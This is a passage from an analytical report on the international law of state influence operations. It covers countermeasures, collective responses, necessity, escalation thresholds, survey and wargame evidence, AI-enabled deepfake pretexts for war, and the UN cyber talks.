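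- State B must choose measures that it can reverse, as far as possible, and must end them once State A complies.
- The response may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Advance notice of countermeasures is a problem online. Participants at a 2022 workshop organised by the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs pointed out that a warned state can protect its systems. Someone also asked how a state could recognise a secret countermeasure as a countermeasure. A state that thinks its servers have failed has no reason to change its behaviour.

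Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, considers the existing rules flexible enough for covert and rapid responses. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to give notice of countermeasures in every case. A sensible compromise is for State B to demand privately that State A stop the operation, without revealing its technical plans. State A would then know how to end the countermeasures, but not how to defend its servers against them.

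While the agents are still talking to voters, State B can stop the breach directly by blocking them, and a short interruption is easy to reverse. After the count there is nothing left to block, but Australia, in a contribution to the UN General Assembly's compendium, describes countermeasures as a way to secure reparation for unlawful conduct as well as an end to it. State B could therefore suspend a fisheries agreement until State A admitted the operation and promised not to repeat it. Shutting down State A's payment system instead would be hard to call proportionate to a campaign that nobody can show changed the result.

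Governments seldom say that they are using countermeasures. Chatham House cites the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument as a rare example of explicit reliance on them. This regulation lets the EU respond to economic coercion that violates the rule against intervention. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to obtain a particular decision, so it would not cover the market case, in which State A demanded nothing.

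Some governments are wary of countermeasures. Delerue quotes a Chinese representative who urged states in 2017 to avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace". Brazil questions whether the International Law Commission's articles on countermeasures went beyond existing customary law. Their caution is understandable, because a state that takes countermeasures decides for itself whether another state has broken the law, and a powerful state can do so with less fear of retaliation.

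### The 2018 American operation

The best-known forceful response to an influence operation came during the American midterm elections of November 2018. The *Washington Post* reported the following February that the US military's Cyber Command had cut the Internet Research Agency's internet access on election day and for a short time afterwards. President Donald Trump confirmed the operation in a 2020 interview. On any usual view, it was not a use of "force" in the legal sense. The US government has not publicly explained the operation's basis in international law.

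A lawyer could defend the operation as a countermeasure because it was brief and American officials had repeatedly told Russia to stop interfering. But the United States would have had to show that the agency's conduct was attributable to Russia, which its prosecutors had not needed to prove, and that the fake accounts breached a rule of international law.

The US government may have thought that it needed no legal excuse. In March 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said there was not enough consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent. On that reasoning, cutting off the agency was retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. This reading probably fits American policy best, but it would leave the United States little legal ground for complaint if Russia briefly disconnected an American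 campaign group on election day.

A Russian outlet linked to the agency claimed that the attackers had destroyed two hard drives in Russia and wiped servers the outlet rented in Sweden and Estonia. If so, the operation was less reversible than the American reports suggested. Even if it qualified as a countermeasure against Russia, that would not excuse any breach of Swedish or Estonian rights.

According to Delerue, no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though some may have done so in secret. The 2018 operation is therefore good evidence of what a government was willing to do, but not of what it believed the law allowed.

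### Help from other states

If State B lacks the skill to disable State A's servers, it may ask a more capable ally to do it. The ally can expel diplomats, impose sanctions, share evidence or close servers on its own territory, whether or not State B's rights extend to it. Before Moldova's 2025 election, for example, the EU sent a team to help the government deal with hybrid threats. It is disputed whether an ally may help in ways that would breach its own obligations to State A.

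Delerue distinguishes two grounds for an ally's help. One is a request from the injured state, and Delerue calls help given on this ground a collective countermeasure. The other is a breach of an obligation owed to all states, or to a group that includes the ally. Governments often confuse the two grounds. Delerue found that only 11 of the 33 states with published positions in June 2025 had addressed either.

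| Government | Help at the victim's request | Response to a breach owed to a wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2019, 2021) | Argued for it, then treated it as permitted | No stated view |
| France (2019) | Rejects it | No stated view |
| New Zealand (2020) | Open to it in limited circumstances | No stated view |
| Canada (2022) | Finds too little support for it so far | No stated view |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
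| Denmark (2023) | Unclear | Sees room for it |
| Ireland, Costa Rica (2023) | Accept it | Accept it |
| Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) | No stated view | Accept it |

Estonia argues that fairness requires letting allies take countermeasures on behalf of a targeted state. A small state may have no useful countermeasure of its own, and it would be odd if allies could fight for it after an armed attack but could not disable a server for it after something less serious. Opponents argue that each additional participant makes it harder to keep the response proportionate. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's work on these rules, noted that countermeasures, especially collective ones, recalled a history of "power politics and gunboat diplomacy".

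The Nicaragua judgment weighs heavily against Estonia's view, though it may not settle the question. The International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring countries could have justified countermeasures only by those countries, not by the United States. However, the American measures involved force, and Crawford thought the Court might have decided differently if the neighbours had asked for help.

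Support for letting other states respond to breaches of obligations owed to all states would not help State B much in the persuasion case, because sovereignty and non-intervention are normally duties owed to the particular state that suffers the breach. State B might argue instead that State A denied State B's people self-determination, since the International Court of Justice has recognised respect for self-determination as an obligation owed to all states. Poland, Austria and Colombia could then consider helping, but few governments have described foreign influence on a vote as a denial of self-determination.

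Dias concludes that there is not yet enough evidence for a general right to respond to breaches of obligations owed to everyone, although support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A cautious ally would therefore give only lawful help and let State B take any countermeasures itself.

### Necessity and the Security Council

The plea of necessity excuses a breach even when no other state has done anything wrong, so State B could rely on it without knowing who ran the operation. According to Slovenia, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea.

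The false medical advice fits best, since Slovenia includes the health of the population among its examples. Suppose the agents run on a server in State C, which does not answer State B's calls overnight while people are drinking poison. State B might lawfully disable the server for a few hours if public warnings and platform removals could not stop the deaths. In the persuasion case, State B could postpone the vote or hold it again, so a breach would rarely be the only way to protect the vote.

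Economic emergencies are harder to judge. After its financial collapse in 2001, Argentina pleaded necessity against foreign investors who said it had broken its promises to them. An arbitral tribunal rejected the plea in 2005, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. A year later, another tribunal accepted the plea for part of the same crisis. State B would have a stronger case that it did not contribute to its crisis, which began with someone else's forgery. But it would need the plea only for measures that break an obligation, such as freezing transfers abroad that a treaty guarantees, and not for lending money to its own bank.

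State B could also go to the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and that finding doesn't require an armed attack. In October 1997, NATO-led peacekeepers with a Council mandate seized Bosnian Serb television transmitters that had broadcast propaganda against them. The operation took place under a peace agreement in a country recovering from war, so it is a weak precedent for two states at peace.

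The veto limits this route when State A is a permanent member or has one as an ally. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it, but a permanent member may still veto binding measures. Participants in the Estonian workshop observed that a permanent member could therefore benefit if a dispute escalated, though it would also suffer politically.

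### Answering with an influence operation

State B can reply in kind by openly broadcasting accurate information to State A's citizens about what their government did. This breaks no rule, so it needs no justification. It is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response. In 2018, according to the *New York Times*, US Cyber Command sent messages to individual Russian operatives telling them it had identified them. Those messages would also be retorsion if they were accurate and contained no unlawful threat.

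Suppose instead that State B's agents pose as citizens of State A and try to turn State A's population against its government. State B cannot easily call this lawful while claiming that State A's identical conduct was a prohibited intervention. It would have to concede that its operation is unlawful in principle and defend it as a countermeasure.

That defence would be difficult to make. State B cannot reliably reverse persuasion, since people do not return to their old opinions when the campaign ends. If the campaign is secret, State A's leaders would not clearly know what they must do to end it unless State B told them privately. The campaign also deceives people who did nothing wrong, which may interfere with their right to form opinions freely. False medical advice would be unlawful whatever State A had done first.

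States have used fake accounts against each other. In December 2020 Facebook removed rival networks of fake accounts that had targeted the Central African Republic and Mali and denounced one another. It linked one network to people associated with the French military and the others to people connected with the Internet Research Agency. France did not acknowledge its side of the operation or offer a legal defence of it. Justifying the operation as a countermeasure against Russia would not have excused any breach of the two African states' rights. Similarly, a countermeasure against China would not have excused any breach of the Philippines' rights in the American campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine, whose audience was in the Philippines.

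### What victims have called it

No government is known to have formally claimed that an influence operation alone was a use of force. American politicians have come close in public remarks. In October 2017 Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that when one country interferes in another's elections, "that is warfare". But the United States did not accuse Russia of breaching Article 2(4) or report any act of self-defence to the Security Council.

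Governments seldom name a less serious breach either. In 2016 Obama accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior", a phrase that identifies no legal rule. Britain went a little further in 2018, when it blamed the GRU for cyber operations that included the theft of emails before the American election. It called them a "flagrant violation of international law" but did not say which rule had been broken.

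The pattern continued in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) justifies November's listings by citing actions "undermining and threatening democracy, stability or security". That wording follows the conditions for EU sanctions and leaves open whether Russia broke international law. The omission is striking because the Council had gone a long way towards attributing the campaign to the Russian state. According to Martin, the Council alleged that a senior official in Russia's presidential administration had to approve the Social Design Agency's major operations.

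Georgia was more specific after an operation in October 2019 defaced thousands of websites and interrupted television broadcasts, saying that Russia had infringed its sovereignty. The attackers had hacked computers, so Georgia did not have to argue that words alone were a breach. There is no complete count of such protests, but states clearly seldom name the rule they think was broken, and the known cases in which they do tend to involve hacking.

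States may use the word "countermeasures" more loosely than lawyers do. In December 2025 Germany summoned Russia's ambassador over hacking and a disinformation campaign before the German election, and promised "countermeasures". The steps that followed included EU sanctions, which lawyers would normally call retorsion.

Governments have several reasons to keep their accusations vague. A precise accusation invites questions about evidence, creates pressure for a stronger response, and may restrict what the accuser's own intelligence services can do. Allies also find it easier to sign a joint statement that doesn't mention sovereignty, since Britain doesn't recognise sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations. The Elcano Royal Institute's 2022 paper *EU declarations, DDoS attacks, and the erosion of norms and rules* found deliberate inconsistencies in how EU members applied international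 law to cyber operations after Russia invaded Ukraine. This is a reason not to assume that every choice of words reflects a legal theory.

### How far silence is evidence of law

States' silence can help form customary law. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may show that they accept it as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it.

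Covert influence operations often fail the first condition, because the victim may not know about them or who ran them. Even a government that knows may keep the fact secret. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on American intelligence assessments, some of them classified, of Russian operations that used AI-generated disinformation. While an assessment stays secret, nobody can treat the government's public silence as consent. The Estonian workshop noted that a state may also stay silent because it needs time to finish its investigation.

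Silence in national positions is also weak evidence. Delerue found that 22 of 33 states had said nothing about countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. Some may be undecided, and others may not want to limit their options. A Council of Europe document reports that many states with no published position were interested in producing one but lacked a clear method and practical guidance. Silence due to a small foreign ministry's lack of staff is not evidence that the state supports France's view or Estonia's.

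The absence of any formal claim of force carries more weight. Since 2016 several victims have blamed a state for an operation and responded in public. They could have called it force and still responded peacefully. None made that claim, which is reasonable evidence that governments do not currently regard persuasion as force, though some may have held back to avoid pressure for military action.

The same practice is much weaker evidence of whether states consider these operations unlawful intervention. A government that only expels diplomats or imposes lawful sanctions does not need to decide whether the other state broke a rule. Its choice is equally consistent with believing that the operation was lawful and with believing that it was unlawful but too difficult to prove.

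### Responses in the two test cases

The table shows which further responses become available as the label becomes more serious. It leaves out necessity and the Security Council, because neither depends on these labels.

| If the operation is | Persuasion case | Market case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful influence | Expose the agents, remove accounts, hold a new vote if domestic law allows, expel diplomats, impose lawful sanctions | Correct the story, halt trading, guarantee deposits, prosecute suspects, expel diplomats, impose lawful sanctions |
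| A violation of sovereignty | Countermeasures, such as briefly disabling the agents' servers in State A (not on the British view of sovereignty) | Countermeasures, such as suspending a financial services agreement until State A pays compensation (not on the British view) |
| A prohibited intervention | The same countermeasures, with wider support and perhaps more room under proportionality | The same countermeasures, with wider support and perhaps more room under proportionality |
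| A use of force | Still no force in reply on the majority view, though more states might accept countermeasures by allies; self-defence on the American view | The same |
| An armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force, which a warning or a new vote would usually make unnecessary | Necessary and proportionate force, which a rescue of the bank would usually make unnecessary |

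## Escalation when the threshold is unclear

State B can choose a lawful response and still start a war, because State A will react to what it thinks the response means. State A's original operation carries the same risk. Its leaders may intend a bank run as pressure short of war, while State B's generals take it for the start of an invasion. Nuclear strategists' work on this problem helps explain why an uncertain legal threshold is dangerous.

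### Ladders and visible limits

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured escalation as a ladder. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* describes him as acutely aware of the gradations between conventional skirmishes and nuclear strikes. In 1965 he listed 44 rungs, from a minor diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war, with thresholds between groups of rungs where leaders would hesitate. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, quotes a later definition in which a conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold that "one or more of the participants" consider significant. Under this definition, if State B regards a run on its largest bank as crossing such a threshold, the conflict has escalated, even if State A didn't know the threshold existed.

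The economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies who cannot trust each other keep a war limited. He concluded that limits hold when both sides can recognise them and each expects the other to do so. His best-known example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Enemies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, but a limit that allowed some gas would need an agreement on how much, where and against whom.

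The line between armed and unarmed conduct is clear in the way a ban on all gas weapons is clear, because both governments can see whether a missile has landed. A threshold of "serious effects" is more like a limit on how much gas may be used. The two governments would have to agree on how much money a bank must lose and for how many days its customers must go without wages. Schneider lists features that make a threshold strong, including an agreed definition, a long precedent, openly conducted actions and direct effects. A threshold for covert influence operations has none of these, since the effects depend on other people's decisions and governments have not agreed on what would make such an operation force.

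Farrell and Glaser (2017) apply Schelling's idea to cyber operations in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*. They observe that American policy assumes governments will react to an attack's effects and largely ignore its means. If governments instead see cyber and physical attacks as different in kind, answering a cyberattack with a bomb may look like escalation even when both cause the same damage.

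An effects-based legal test sometimes sets a clear limit, however. Deaths can be counted, so "operations that kill people" is nearly as clear a limit as "operations that use weapons". The limit becomes less clear when governments add economic harm and loss of function, as several have, because those come in degrees.

### Whether people treat equal harm equally

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public judges attacks by their effects. As they explain in Good Authority, a political science site, they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and asked each to read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. The scenarios varied the means of attack and the damage, so the researchers could compare responses to equal harm from different weapons. The table shows how many participants supported retaliatory airstrikes when the attack killed thousands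 of Americans.

| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

If respondents had cared only about effects, the three figures would have been about the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, or may find it less frightening than bombs. They also note that cyberattacks are harder to attribute, so some of the gap may reflect doubts about the culprit. The sample was modest for an experiment with so many scenarios, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

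Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which presents people with scenarios whose features vary at random, and found public support for answering a cyberattack in kind. Inkstick's *Ladder theory part II* reports that respondents chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and that billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. This matters for the market case because the American government's legal position is based mainly on physical harm, while American voters may want a similar response to a ruined bank and to a handful of deaths.

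The closest study to the persuasion case is by the American political scientists Tomz and Weeks, who surveyed 2,948 US adults in March and April 2018. Every participant read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election. Depending on the group, a foreign country (China, Turkey or Pakistan) stayed out, endorsed a candidate, made threats, or manipulated information, campaign money or voting machines. Only 5% disapproved of the country's behaviour when it stayed out, and an endorsement raised disapproval by 35 percentage points.

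Reactions depended heavily on who benefited. According to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when the foreign country endorsed a Republican but by 26 when it endorsed a Democrat. Republicans showed a similar double standard, which persisted even when the foreign country manipulated voting machines. Tomz and Weeks also found that Americans rejected a military response, even when the interference harmed their own party. Many citizens of State B who wanted the referendum result that State A produced might therefore not feel attacked.

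These findings agree with the wider research. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how secrecy affects support for retaliation, notes that earlier work found people supported retaliating after cyberattacks that cause casualties but preferred restraint after electoral interference. Nearly all these respondents were Americans answering questions about hypothetical events, and a government under attack might behave differently from its voters.

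### What happens in wargames

Wargames come closer to a government's decisions because players have to choose a response and then deal with the other side's reply. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports on a series of wargames and survey experiments in which cyber operations seemed to moderate international crises. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, drew the same conclusion from simulations and surveys. They argue that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without military force.

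The American response to Iran in June 2019 fits that account. According to an article in War on the Rocks, after Iran shot down a US drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes at the last minute but let a cyber operation go ahead. The main publicly known case of physical force in response to hacking is Israel's strike on a Hamas hacking unit in May 2019. Healey and Jervis (2020) stress that Hamas is not a state and that Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty. Israel and Hamas were also exchanging fire at the time, so the strike is a poor guide to what State B would do in peacetime.

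The largest recent experiment is Tantalus, a wargame with 1,090 players across 394 games, described in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026). In each turn, players chose an action, received any threats other players had made, and could change their minds before the action took effect. This let the researchers observe successful deterrence, which is normally invisible because nothing happens. Threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned physical attack, but players made far fewer threats against cyber operations, which they seemed to accept as inevitable.

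If governments do the same with influence operations, they may give up a useful tool. The inference is uncertain, though, because Tantalus tested cyber operations in general, and a threat to punish persuasion may be less believable than a threat to punish sabotage.

Other researchers are less reassured about cyber crises. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) notes that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and advises policymakers not to count on a way to de-escalate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game that combined cyber and nuclear weapons and had 580 players. Confidence in their ability to hack the enemy encouraged players to attack its nuclear forces aggressively. This was more dangerous than players' fear of their own cyber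 weaknesses, which did not push them towards early nuclear use.

Healey and Jervis's *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. In calm periods, cyber operations can reduce tension by giving leaders an alternative to bombing. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities can speed up escalation to war because each side fears losing its advantage if it waits. If that is right, the encouraging record since 2016 may be of little use in predicting the effects of an influence operation that takes place while two armies are already on alert.

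### Why the gap with the law matters

Most governments decide whether an operation is a use of force by its effects, but the public evidently judges partly by the means used. A government that relies only on the legal test can therefore misjudge how its own voters and its opponent will react.

Suppose State A launches a cyberattack that kills 3,000 people in State B. State B's lawyers may correctly advise that it has suffered an armed attack, but if the American figures apply there, fewer than half of its citizens would support airstrikes. State A may read the same polls and conclude that State B's threats are empty. If State B's leaders strike anyway, State A will have prepared for the wrong response.

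The market case could produce the opposite error. Voters who have lost their savings may demand retaliation that would be illegal under most governments' reading of the law. State B's leaders might then stretch the definition of force to satisfy them, while State A expects only sanctions because for decades states have not treated economic pressure as force.

### For and against ambiguity

Governments can leave their thresholds vague on purpose, because announcing them would let State A know how much harm it can cause safely. If State A does not know which operation would provoke a military response, it may avoid anything that might. Vagueness also lets State B decline to fight over an operation that technically meets its threshold, without appearing to back down.

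Opponents reply that an uncertain threshold encourages State A to test it. State A can cause a small bank run and, if there is no response, try a larger one. It may also misjudge the threshold and cause a war that neither government wanted.

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose State A gains *g* from every extra unit of harm it causes and loses *C* if State B replies with force. State A knows that State B's threshold is somewhere between *L* and *H* and thinks every point in that range equally likely. If it raises the harm from *L* to *s*, it gains *g*(*s* − *L*) but faces a probability of (*s* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*) of losing *C*. Going beyond *L* therefore pays only if

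*g*(*H* − *L*) > *C*.

Let *g* be 1 and *C* be 50. If the threshold is between 40 and 60, State A would gain at most 20 by crossing the whole range, so it stops at 40. If State B had announced a threshold of 50, State A would have gone almost to 50. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 20 to 80, State A could gain up to 60 by crossing the range, and it does better by continuing to escalate. In this model, uncertainty about the threshold deters State A when the range is narrow but encourages probing when it is wide.

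The threshold is very uncertain for influence operations. One government looks for deaths and physical destruction, while another might treat a frozen banking system as enough to count as a use of force. *C* is the loss that State A expects, so it shrinks if State A doubts that any state would go to war over a rumour.

Deliberate ambiguity also depends on a government privately knowing where its threshold is. NATO openly prefers to keep its threshold vague, but the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, writes that there has "seemingly been no serious discussion" within NATO of which cyberattacks would trigger a collective response. If so, 32 governments might have to settle the question within hours during a crisis.

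State B can avoid much of the danger by publishing a list of operations it would regard as armed attacks without saying how it would respond to them. Self-defence is a right, not a duty, so the list would not commit State B to using force. State A would then know which operations to avoid but could not predict the consequences of carrying one out.

### For and against a lower threshold

Some of the problem would disappear if governments agreed that a large enough influence operation counted as a use of force. Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that milder responses have not stopped the operations. The Washington Post found no evidence that disconnecting the Internet Research Agency in 2018 had dissuaded Russia from later cyberattacks. AI also makes deception cheaper, so deterring it may require a harsher penalty.

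But a threat deters only if the target believes it. The surveys suggest that voters would oppose a war over electoral interference, and the rules of necessity and proportionality would usually forbid a strike even if the operation counted as an armed attack. State A would therefore have good reason to doubt the threat and go ahead with the operation. If State B then did not carry out the threat, its warnings about lethal operations would also be less convincing.

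A lower threshold would also apply to everyone. Schneider notes that American strategy needs two thresholds, one that keeps the United States' own operations from provoking violence and a higher one that deters others from devastating attacks. She calls the resulting difficulty a "hypocrisy problem". If a network of fake accounts could count as a use of force, the American campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine might have qualified too.

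Lowering the use-of-force threshold to cover persuasion would add to the danger of war over speech, which broad definitions of information war already raise. A narrow rule that covered only secret and deliberate falsehoods would reduce that danger, but the government that felt injured would be the first to decide what was false. The case against lowering the threshold for persuasion is therefore much stronger than the case for it. That case is weaker for an operation that stops a country's payments for weeks, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the message.

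### From a bank run to a war

In one version of the market case, neither government wants to fight. State B's parliament is about to vote on sanctions, and State A wants to show what they would cost.

| Event | What it means to the government responsible | How the other government may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| State A's agents spread the forged evidence, the bank closes and payments freeze | Pressure that stays safely below the level of force | State B thinks State A is paralysing the country before an invasion |
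| State B searches its networks and finds State A's spyware in the power grid | Old espionage, unconnected with the bank | State B thinks State A is about to cut off its electricity |
| State B disables the data centre that runs the agents | A limited countermeasure | The centre also carries military messages, so State A thinks State B is cutting off its forces before an attack |
| State A disperses its missile launchers | Protection against a surprise strike | State B thinks State A is preparing to fire |
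| State B bombs the data centre | A reply that costs State A less than the bank's collapse cost State B | State A sees the first bomb of a war and fires its missiles |

A state could realistically mistake spyware for preparation for a cyberattack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, explains that the two are hard to tell apart because both begin with someone breaking into a network and staying there. Scholars disagree about whether a state that found such an intruder would respond with force.

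In the last event, the two states apply different thresholds. State B compares effects and believes it has been restrained, while State A looks at the means and sees that State B was the first to use a weapon. On most governments' view of the law, State A would have the better argument, because the bank run was probably not an armed attack and the bombing probably was. State B, the original victim, has therefore given State A a claim to self-defence.

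No known conflict has followed this path, which requires four misreadings before the bombing. If each had an independent 20% chance, all four would happen in about one in 600 such crises. But a government that already expects an attack will interpret the next event in that light, so the chances are not independent. If the first misreading has a 20% chance and each later one 60%, all four would happen in about one in 23 crises. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why correcting the first misreading is so important. State B's central bank could do that by keeping the bank open, and State A could do it by denying any military plans through a private channel, if State B still trusted State A.

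### Fabricated pretexts

So far the two governments have made honest mistakes, but a government that has already decided on war may invent the attack it claims to be answering. On 31 August 1939, German agents posing as Poles seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish. Germany invaded Poland the next morning and cited border incidents as a justification.

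In early February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. They did not publish the intelligence, and Russia denied the claim. Two weeks later, Russian-backed leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an urgent evacuation because an attack was supposedly imminent. The files' metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier.

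AI lets a state fake a pretext for war without corpses or actors, and without involving anyone who might later confess. The deepfake only has to fool experts until troops are moving. It can still fail if other governments expect it, which is why the United States publicised in advance an alleged Russian plan to stage a pretext for invading Ukraine.

A fabrication can also deceive a government that did not want war. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the matter ended there. Five months later, hackers put false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of its state news agency. Neighbouring governments treated them as real despite Qatar's denial, and cut ties with Qatar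 within two weeks. These governments had older quarrels with Qatar, so the quotations may have been more an excuse than a cause.

Inventing an armed attack gives a state no right of self-defence. The law is less settled if State B is deceived. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, which suggests that a sincere belief is not enough. Some lawyers would still excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, but they would have to decide how carefully a government must check a video when it may have only minutes to respond. A third state could exploit this with a false flag operation, planting the deepfake at almost no cost and leaving the other two to fight.

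Deepfakes also make real evidence less convincing. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Ireland, who found that some people dismissed real footage of the war in Ukraine as fake. A state that has suffered an armed attack may therefore struggle to persuade its allies in time that the attack happened.

American commanders have given similar warnings in 2026. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, said adversaries could use advanced AI to produce convincing disinformation and support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said AI was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, and he feared this would make it harder to unite a response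 to an attack (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). In the same article, a former State Department official said the United States had given up important tools for detecting foreign influence and was "largely flying blind".

A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that adversaries are already using these methods below the level of armed conflict, and that American military doctrine is not adapting as quickly. These judgements come from people who run such programmes or argue for more of them, and none describes an AI deception that has started a war. Their point about shorter decision times is still plausible, because officials with less time to check are more likely to make each of the misreadings in the market case.

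### Why the United Nations has not settled the line

A shared definition of force would remove some of this risk. Between 2021 and 2025, a UN working group open to all member states discussed how international law applies to cyber operations. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a UN research institute's study of the talks, counts 73 states that spoke about international law at the final session in July 2025. Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Finland asked at that session for specific wording on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force. Israel and Russia were among the states that resisted, because governments disagreed on the question.

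The working group adopted its reports by consensus, so a few determined governments could block wording they opposed. States did agree that an operation below the threshold of force may still violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention. This wording assumes that a threshold exists but gives no guidance on where it lies.

Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, among others, argued that existing law has gaps and that states should negotiate a binding treaty. Most Western governments answered that the law is sufficient and that states only need to understand it better. A precise threshold would advance the Western approach, so Russia has a reason to oppose one. Israel is not among the states seeking a treaty, but its published position leaves room to re-examine, as state practice develops, whether a use of force requires physical damage. It may therefore have wanted to avoid committing itself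 too soon.

States disagreed even more about self-defence. Some insisted that it applies to a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack, while Cuba, supported by Russia and Syria, renewed its objection from 2017. Leaving the question open also risks escalation, because each government then applies its own answer.

The talks did produce one practical safeguard, a directory of official contacts that governments can use during an incident. Several states said it could reduce the risk of misunderstanding. In the market case, State B could use it to ask about the spyware before concluding that an attack was coming.

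The permanent Global Mechanism that replaced the working group returned to international law at its first full session in July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland spoke for 33 states from every region and proposed five subjects for structured discussion, one of them the prohibition of force together with self-defence. The group, which included Brazil, the Netherlands and Finland, acknowledged that important questions remained open and wanted delegates to work through realistic scenarios. It named attacks on hospitals, water systems and energy networks, but did not mention operations that work only by deceiving people.

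Australia, speaking for another group, said that common understandings would lower the risk of miscalculation. The Pacific island states asked for more legal training first and warned against moving towards new binding rules before smaller countries could participate fully. These statements set an agenda for the Mechanism but did not propose a definition of force.

At the start of the same meeting, Ukraine used its right of reply to accuse Russia of spreading disinformation in the previous day's debate, and jokingly called the exchange a practical exercise in recognising it.
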